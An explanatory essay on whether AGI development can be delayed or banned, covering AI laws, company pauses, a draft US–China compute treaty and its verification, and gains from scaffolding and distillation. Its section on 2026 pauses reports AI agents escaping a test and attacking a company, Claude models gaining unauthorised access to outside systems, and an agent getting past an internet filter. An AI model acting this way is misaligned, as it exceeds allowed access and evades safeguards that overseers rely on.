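Enacted AI laws do not forbid any level of general ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The American bill uses the same threshold, but the European act only requires developers who cross it to assess and reduce the risks. The act does prohibit some uses of AI. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery but postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

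California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly about transparency. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported all three because developers should have to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main federal measures are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a process for developers to share models with the government before release. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in each company, but it has no legal force, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

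The Office of Rep. Trahan has published a discussion draft of a federal law that includes a test of whether a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer who expected AGI to cure most diseases could meet that test while accepting a considerable chance of disaster. None of these measures would stop a company that was willing to complete the required paperwork. They would give officials information about frontier projects, which a government would need if it later decided to prohibit them.

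### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's proposals go further than these laws. In June 2026 he compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted independent testers to examine the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. He added that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

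His outline of 30 November would apply earlier, requiring companies to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Common Dreams reports that he also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

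The wait is meant to keep people involved in a process that has already begun to speed up. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

If developers had to wait 60 days before using each generation of models to help build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four. If AGI were five generations away, the rule would delay it by 10 to 15 months in total, or less if developers used the waiting time for other necessary work, but it would not prevent it.

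Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that Amodei's waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think judging models one by one is bound to fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, with official approval.

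Both criticisms are sound if the aim is to prevent AGI, but Amodei says he doesn't want to prevent it. His outline could still affect whether AGI is inevitable. A government that can block a model for failing a safety threshold can keep blocking it until a developer meets the threshold. If nobody ever learned how to make AGI safe enough, this power could postpone AGI indefinitely, provided that officials could recognise the danger and were willing to act on it.

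### The pauses of 2026

Companies have stopped some of their work before any law required it. OpenAI has listed the most pauses. In July a group of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the first pauses that followed. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests, and described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

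| Company | What it stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The start of its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and the safety review after it | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September | No end date announced |
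| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | No new date announced |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | The three break-ins | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | A wish to improve security and alignment first | At least six weeks |

*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributed OpenAI's September pause to the filter incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters reported the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the Wall Street Journal. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's pre-training with his November outline.

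These pauses disprove the simplest version of the inevitability claim, that a company facing competition can never stop. Two leading developers chose to stop valuable work, though no law required it and they had no guarantee that rivals would do the same. In nearly every case, they did so after something had visibly gone wrong.

The company pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would give up AGI. Both companies stopped to fix specific problems and said or implied that they would resume. The pauses of known length were also shorter than the roughly four-month lead over the best open-weight models, so a company with that lead could stop for six weeks and still be ahead. A company that expected to fall behind permanently would face a much harder choice.

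A company's earlier promise to pause might not bind it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and that Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. But Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic weakened its pledge in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

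Some industry leaders have said they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined them. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. A national law could satisfy the part of this condition about other companies, since it would bind every company in the country at once.

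### Whether money defeats regulation

Many people doubt that any government would pass such a law, because so much money now depends on AI. The record in the United States partly supports them. Congress has done little to restrain the industry, and state laws mostly require disclosure, which leading companies can accept. In a post on X quoted by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, criticised Anthropic for having supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. He thinks the company should be judged by this rather than by its chief executive's essays.

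Opponents of a ban also have an argument that appeals to voters. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), a think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake", arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

The industry does not always win, however. Americans voted on about 45 local data-centre measures in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Voters were therefore willing to obstruct some of the world's richest companies when they expected to suffer the effects themselves.

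It is less clear that they were voting against AI. Tom's Hardware and Landes both attribute the results mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. In June, however, Amodei had said that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, the same voters might support national restrictions. If their concerns are mainly local, a company can win them over by paying for its own power supply, or it can build in another county.

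Polls also suggest that Americans are increasingly worried about AI, as Roussel and colleagues note, but respondents give up nothing by saying so. A better test would be whether voters still supported a ban after it took away a product they used or reduced the value of their pensions, but no country has tried this. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have also supported a ban by endorsing the Sanders and Casar bill. The evidence so far shows that financial interests make strong regulation difficult, especially while the harm seems remote, but not that they would still block it after a disaster.

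### Whether the work would move abroad

Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry object to a pause in one country without an international agreement. The strength of this objection depends on the country. A ban in Brazil or Canada would hardly affect AGI development, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China. A ban in the United States would cover most of the leading companies and most of the world's AI computing power.

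Researchers could emigrate within weeks, but companies would need years of construction and millions of chips to rebuild their data centres abroad. The main danger is that factories in Taiwan could sell foreign developers the new chips that American companies no longer bought. A ban without export controls might then speed up the rivals it was meant to make less important.

To try to deal with this, the sponsors' bill would make export controls part of a policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Its ban on funding could also discourage American investors from paying for projects overseas. S. 4214, a separate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed safety laws. According to Congress.wiki, it would also restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This would give other governments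 a reason to copy the ban, at least if they depended on American chips.

China would be the hardest case for an American ban. Once Chinese companies had caught up with the last American models, they would have to continue with much less computing power and no newer American models to copy. A ban with strict export controls might therefore delay AGI by several years if AGI needs far more computing power than anyone uses now. The delay could be much shorter if AGI needs only slightly more, or if Chinese researchers found better methods.

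An American ban might also change China's incentives. If Chinese leaders feared losing control of AGI and were developing it mainly because the Americans were, a verifiable halt would remove their main reason to take the risk. If they wanted AGI for its economic or military value regardless, the halt would give them an opportunity to take the lead.

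## An international agreement and its verification

If the United States and China stopped developing AGI together, neither would have to fear that the other would get ahead during the pause, but other countries might still catch up. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the frontier in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably reach it in a couple of years. An agreement to postpone AGI for decades would therefore have to bind nearly everyone able to build it, and its members would need ways to check on each other.

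### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft of such an agreement. Its stated purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but it would also postpone AGI, because they want it to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The United States and China would form an executive council in which each had a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The central rules limit training compute.

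| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site, and developers may use only methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Prohibited |

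The upper limit is well below the current frontier, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 exceeded it almost sixfold. The last rule is needed because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them but could try to stop large improvements to them.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site and register it. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

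The draft also prohibits some research, including work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Inspectors could interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

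Countries would have a reason to join because non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without being a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could begin with sanctions and go on to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

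Scher and colleagues do not intend the ban to be permanent. They suggest lifting it once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop the technology. The ban could continue indefinitely if these conditions were never met.

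### Aguirre's caps and liability rules

Aguirre proposes limits on both training compute and the computing power a finished system may use, enforced by law and by security features built into AI chips. The second limit would restrict how fast a system could run and how many copies could work together. For example, if a system needed 10¹⁵ operations a second to work at human speed, a cap of 10¹⁷ would allow 100 copies at that speed, or one copy working 100 times as fast, but not the millions of copies that Amodei describes.

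Such a cap has become more important since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. They focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much, and they warned that governments would also have to control the running of models once that changed. METR found that AI's contribution to research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that models can now speed up AI research substantially.

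Aguirre's liability rules depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer of a system high in all three would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system caused even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for a safe harbour, which would exempt them from strict liability. The riskiest systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development.

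These liability rules would make AGI a worse investment, because its owners would have to weigh possible damages against their profits. They would have little effect on an army that built AGI in secret, since nobody could sue it in time. A disaster could also cost far more than any company could pay, so liability could not replace the caps.

Aguirre would still permit what he calls "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties at a high level. A superhuman system for designing drugs could qualify if it worked only on drugs and under human direction. MIRI's draft also encourages specialised systems, but is much stricter about general ones and about research. Aguirre thinks governments could start with national oversight and liability, and reach international agreements later. He too accepts that humanity might one day decide to build more powerful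 systems.

### What inspectors could check

The two designs differ on how far governments can rely on the chips themselves. Aguirre compares the security features he wants to those in modern phones. Scher and colleagues think the owners of current chips could probably bypass such controls. They cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable government. Until then, they want inspectors on site, and they would switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

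The table summarises the main checks. Its ratings largely follow the judgements of Scher and colleagues, who want the agreement to succeed. No country has tried the whole system.

| Check | What it could establish | How reliable it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | High for 100,000 H100s, fairly high for 10,000, low for fewer than 100 |
| Registers, sales records and site visits | How many chips each owner has | High for declared sites, lower for hidden or smuggled chips |
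| Monitoring of chip factories | Where new chips go | Fairly high while a few factories make nearly all of them |
| Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic | Whether declared chips are training a model or running one | Fairly high with inspectors present, doubtful without them |
| Code, data and repeated runs | Whether a declared training run followed the rules | Fairly high, but useless for undeclared runs |
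| Interviews and informants | Secret sites and forbidden research | Better for large projects than for small ones |

Network measurements are useful because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, so that a company could still serve its customers but not train a large new model. This would work only as long as training needed fast connections. Inspectors could check records by repeating some of the computations an operator had declared and comparing the results.

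The inventory of existing chips is a weaker part of verification. If inspectors failed to find 1% of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have brought into China, the missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days. The Chinese government could probably find most of the smuggled chips if it wanted to, since it can search its own companies. The greater danger is that a government would hide some chips itself.

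Informants might reveal such a scheme. The draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Suppose each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 people an 18% chance. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower.

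Members could also demand to inspect a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours if the executive council agreed unanimously. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw in the draft, since these two countries are the most able to build AGI in secret. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and would probably take the other's veto as a sign of cheating.

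### How visible an illegal run would be

Suppose a government wants to do a secret training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the government needs about 290 of them. The chips Nvidia is making in 2026 are on average nearly four times as powerful as an H100, so about 75 would be enough, or 25 if the government could wait ten months. The 75 chips would fit in about one large server rack and draw roughly 80 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings can supply. The table shows how this changes for larger runs.

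| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Current Nvidia chips | Power, without cooling | Chance of finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 75 | 80 kW | Low |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 740 | 0.8 MW | Uncertain |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 7,400 | 8 MW | High |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 74,000 | 80 MW | Very high |

A site training a model at the prohibited threshold would not be recognisable by satellite, so inspectors would have to rely on chip registers and informants. But developers have already trained much larger models without producing anything that experts agree is AGI. If AGI needs at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater would have to exceed the threshold a hundredfold and would be much easier to catch. The low threshold therefore provides a margin of safety, though nobody knows how large, and better training methods would shrink it.

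Groups of up to 16 H100s could stay outside the declared sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that a group of 16, using fast 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the slower rate used in the table, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years. Either would make cheating with a single group impractical. But 16 H100s are equivalent to only about four of Nvidia's current chips, so inspectors would have to account for very small numbers of the newer chips.

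### Whether anyone could enforce it

Amodei's main objection is that no enforcement mechanism would bind authoritarian states. The reply implicit in the MIRI draft is that members would monitor one another and have their own reasons to stop anyone who broke the rules. If superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built, China would want to prevent an American project as much as the United States would want to prevent a Chinese one.

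The reply is convincing for most countries. A state without its own chip industry would depend on members for hardware, and the United States and China together could put enormous pressure on it. Threats of force are much less credible between the United States and China themselves. Under the draft, members would agree in advance not to treat a measured strike on an illegal project as an act of aggression, but a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise if another country bombs its data centres.

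Enforcement between the United States and China would therefore depend mostly on what each expected to happen if it cheated. Suppose inspectors discovered a secret Chinese project two years before it could succeed. The United States could resume its own work, and China would be back in the race it had agreed to leave. If Chinese leaders thought that race was likely to end in disaster, they would have a strong reason not to cheat. If they thought they could win it and control the result, early detection would deter them much less.

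In terms of Grace's game, monitoring can supply the trust that a stag hunt requires, but it can't remove the incentive to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma unless it also leads to a penalty or denies the cheater the advantage. Amodei's objection is therefore strongest if leaders see AGI mainly as a prize. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to accept a halt, and little that either has said since suggests otherwise. But a frightening accident could change present leaders' minds or bring others to power.

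### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about the risks of AI but not to limit its development. In 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

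At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not imply that the talks focus on superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

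Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, American officials could explain that the attack was not deliberate. Scher and colleagues also recommend hotlines between the two governments as an early step towards their agreement. But both countries could report every incident and still develop AGI as fast as they liked.

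After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed that it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports. Such exchanges would give future inspectors useful experience. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an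 arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The main reported result in Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included the understanding, VOA reports. In a more general account, the Chinese state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

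Even a binding version of this understanding would not delay AGI, because an army could build an AGI, use it to plan a war and still have an officer approve each major operation.

Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had called regulation a threat to American leadership, so the announcement was a change of tone. At the Shenzhen summit itself, however, he had rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Neither government has committed to slowing AI development.

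### What would make an agreement last

An agreement that postponed AGI for decades would have to survive many changes of government. The analyst Guo Shan told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump has less room to keep even his current promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The next president could ignore an informal understanding.

A halt led by two countries could fail if either one left. If the United States and China each had a 1% chance of leaving in any year, the agreement would have about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. A treaty that both legislatures had ratified, with inspectors and a budget, would be harder to abandon than a personal promise between leaders. Companies that made money from permitted AI might defend the treaty, although others would lobby for its repeal.

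MIRI's draft agreement has no expiry date, but a member could withdraw on a year's notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Arms-control treaties commonly contain such a clause. The departing country would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. This requirement might be enforceable against a small country, but nobody could easily make the United States or China comply.

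Scher and colleagues suggest ways to make leaving the agreement harder. Each side could install switches that could permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working. Members could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These measures would strengthen the agreement, but each government would have to give its rival power over computers its economy relied on.

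The draft agreement lets members keep their AI chips so that people can keep using existing models. This makes the agreement more acceptable to the public, but a country that left could start a large training run almost immediately. If members destroyed their chips and dismantled the factories that make them, a country that left might need ten years or more to rebuild, and the others would have much longer to react. Scher and colleagues chose to let members keep the chips because they are optimistic about monitoring. A government that trusted inspectors less might reasonably prefer the stricter version.

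Better training methods would also force members to lower the limits. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. If they became 1.3 times as efficient each year, it would take about ten and a half years. After that, inspectors might have to monitor computers that ordinary people own, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research.

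The head of the technical body could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could veto the change and keep an outdated limit in place. The same veto would protect the agreement from a government that wanted to relax the rules too early, but it would also make the ban hard to end by consent. If American officials became convinced that AGI was safe and Chinese officials did not, the United States would have to keep waiting or withdraw.

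## Progress that continues under a ban on large training runs

A ban on large training runs would leave existing models in use, and people would keep finding ways to get more out of them. They could give a model better software, let it reason for longer, train smaller models on its answers, or combine many specialised systems. If any of these methods could turn today's AI into AGI, even a perfectly enforced ban might not prevent AGI.

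### Better software around a model

Scaffolding is software built around a model that extends what the model can do without retraining it. It can supply tools, store notes or coordinate several copies of the model. Engineers often call the scaffolding used in a test a harness.

A harness can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. With that harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, and its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with the standard harness.

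*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

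Part of this gain came from restoring the model's access to its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI trains its models to use. Developers can make that kind of gain only once. The better model also mattered more than the better harness. Astra scored higher with the standard harness than GPT-5.6 Sol did with the improved one, although the two tests used different sets of games.

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician uses much more elaborate scaffolding. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes how one agent divides a problem among parallel workstreams, while other agents search the literature, write programs, attempt proofs and review drafts. The system runs on standard commercial models with no special training. In a test by Epoch AI, it solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro,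 the model it is based on, solved 19%. The system also solved three problems that no earlier system had solved.

The comparison overstates what coordination alone achieved. Epoch AI's usual tests limit the number of tokens a model can produce, but the co-mathematician had no such limit and could spend up to 48 hours on each problem. It could also use Deep Think, Google's system for longer reasoning. More rounds of review did not always help. Sometimes the system revised a flawed proof until its reviewing agents could no longer find the error, and sometimes the agents rejected each other's work endlessly while the reasoning got worse.

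Researchers were already trying to measure such gains in 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C operations does as well with some technique as a model trained with C′ operations does without it. The gain is then

C′ / C

so a gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as five times the training compute. The table gives some of their estimates, each for the benchmarks on which researchers had tested the technique.

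| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, stores memories and learns from mistakes | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
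| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

Multiplying these figures together would not give a valid total, because the techniques overlap and most of them help only with certain tasks. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results, and admit that some of their estimates are implausibly high, including one of 1,200,000 for a mathematics benchmark. They did not know how much all the techniques could achieve together. Developers have since built several of the techniques into newer models, so the table is a poor guide to how much improvement is left.

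### Longer and parallel reasoning

A model can also do better by using more computing power on each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this: producing many independent answers, revising one answer repeatedly, and matching the length of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

Simple arithmetic shows when independent answers help. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of n attempts is right is

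1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 100 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts has only a 0.01% chance. For a model that already succeeds 90% of the time, a second attempt raises the chance to 99% and leaves little more to gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states that extra computing helps most when a model is competent but unreliable, while a weak model mostly repeats its failures.

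In practice, repeated attempts help less than this formula implies, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Somebody or something must also recognise the right answer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes that extra computing helps most with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a small programming model given a million attempts at each problem did better than a model trained with about 100 times as much compute but given only a thousand.

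Gains from extra inference computing level off on most tasks. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores on four benchmarks with the number of tokens each model used. In every period he studied, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that extra computing can reduce accuracy, because new answers increasingly resemble old ones and unreliable criticism introduces errors.

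Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to do equally well. The figure is rough, since the token counts he gives for one set of science questions, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. If the factor of 25 held over larger gaps, making up for a hundredfold cut in training compute would take about 630 times as much inference compute, and a thousandfold cut would take nearly 16,000 times as much, but the model's scores would probably level off before it caught up.

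That limit has been rising, however, as newer models can usually use more tokens before their scores level off. Ruiloba Portilla's evidence suggests that a model trained under a low cap could not match a much larger one by reasoning for longer. But he studied only a few benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics, and did not test repeated attempts with a filter to pick the best one.

Long reasoning is also expensive. A developer pays for training once but, as Ord points out, pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. If a model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first AGI might therefore cost more than the people it could replace.

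Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Some of this decline comes from training smaller models to match larger ones, which a strict ban would also restrict, but cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running models would still reduce costs. A government that wanted an AGI for a few important tasks might pay whatever it cost.

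### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Distillation makes an existing ability cheaper and available to more developers. The weaker model (the student) still learns by predicting the next word, but it trains on worked solutions from a stronger model (the teacher) instead of ordinary web pages.

Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a model from 2023 that learned from the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This step used about 2.5% of the compute already spent on training Orca, and Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. They estimate that the technique helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. They add that it cannot improve the largest models, because it requires a better model to learn from.

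Student models can perform nearly as well as their teachers, as DeepSeek's larger distilled models did on a mathematics competition, but Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than others. They also tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their scores may exaggerate how close they come to their teachers. Epoch AI thinks models below a certain size probably cannot have strong general abilities, however they are trained.

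In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of trying to catch up by distilling Claude. If the accusations are true, distillation can spread abilities on a very large scale, even against the wishes of the original model's owner. But Claude already had the abilities they allegedly copied.

A student could pass its teacher if the teacher had extra help. Ord describes a method called iterated distillation and amplification, which DeepMind used in its Go program AlphaGo Zero:

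1. A neural network guides a search through possible moves. The search uses a lot of inference compute and finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
2. The developer trains the network to choose those better moves without the search.
3. The improved network guides a new search, which finds still better moves, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 in 40 days, while the best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, which is professional level. Each network learned from a stronger player, but that player was only an earlier version of the network with more computing power.

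Nobody knows whether this method would work for general intelligence, since most tasks, unlike Go, have no clear score. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company use it successfully for language models, and that progress might stall after a few rounds. Ruiloba Portilla agrees that public data cannot show whether companies are using it. He finds that conditions are becoming more favourable, because the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks at a fixed level of ability has fallen about 73-fold a year.

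This method is the most serious challenge to a cap on training, because it could create new abilities without a stronger model to learn from. But it is still training, and Ord notes that the computing used to generate the data counts towards the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A ban with the same rule would limit how many rounds a developer could complete.

### Whether narrow systems add up to a general one

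A ban might also allow specialised AI systems, which could become so numerous that together they did everything an AGI could do. The engineer Eric Drexler described such a future, which he called "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his account, AI development produces many separate services, each doing a limited task, such as designing proteins or writing contracts, with limited resources. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can eventually cover any task, though no single system has to be a general agent with its own long-term goals.

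One objection is that combining the services is the hard part. Running a company or planning an experiment requires dividing an unfamiliar problem into parts, choosing a service for each, and noticing when the results don't fit together. A system that could do this for nearly any problem would already have much of what people mean by general intelligence. If people did it instead, the services would be very useful but could not replace those people.

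The AI co-mathematician supports this objection. Its coordinating agents rely on general language models to combine the specialised work. Zheng and colleagues write that planning a research project in advance is often impossible, because finding the right sequence of steps amounts to solving the problem. They judge that current models are far behind people at deciding what to do when something unexpected happens. So a thousand narrow tools would not automatically add up to an AGI. But general models that could coordinate such tools already exist, and a ban on new training would not remove them.

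In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that AI tools built for specific tasks don't have to become general. He points out that systems that recognise speech, generate images or play games are often superhuman at their own tasks and use far less computing than frontier models. He would rather give doctors and physicists better tools than build artificial ones. He accepts that cures would then arrive later, which he calls "a real cost".

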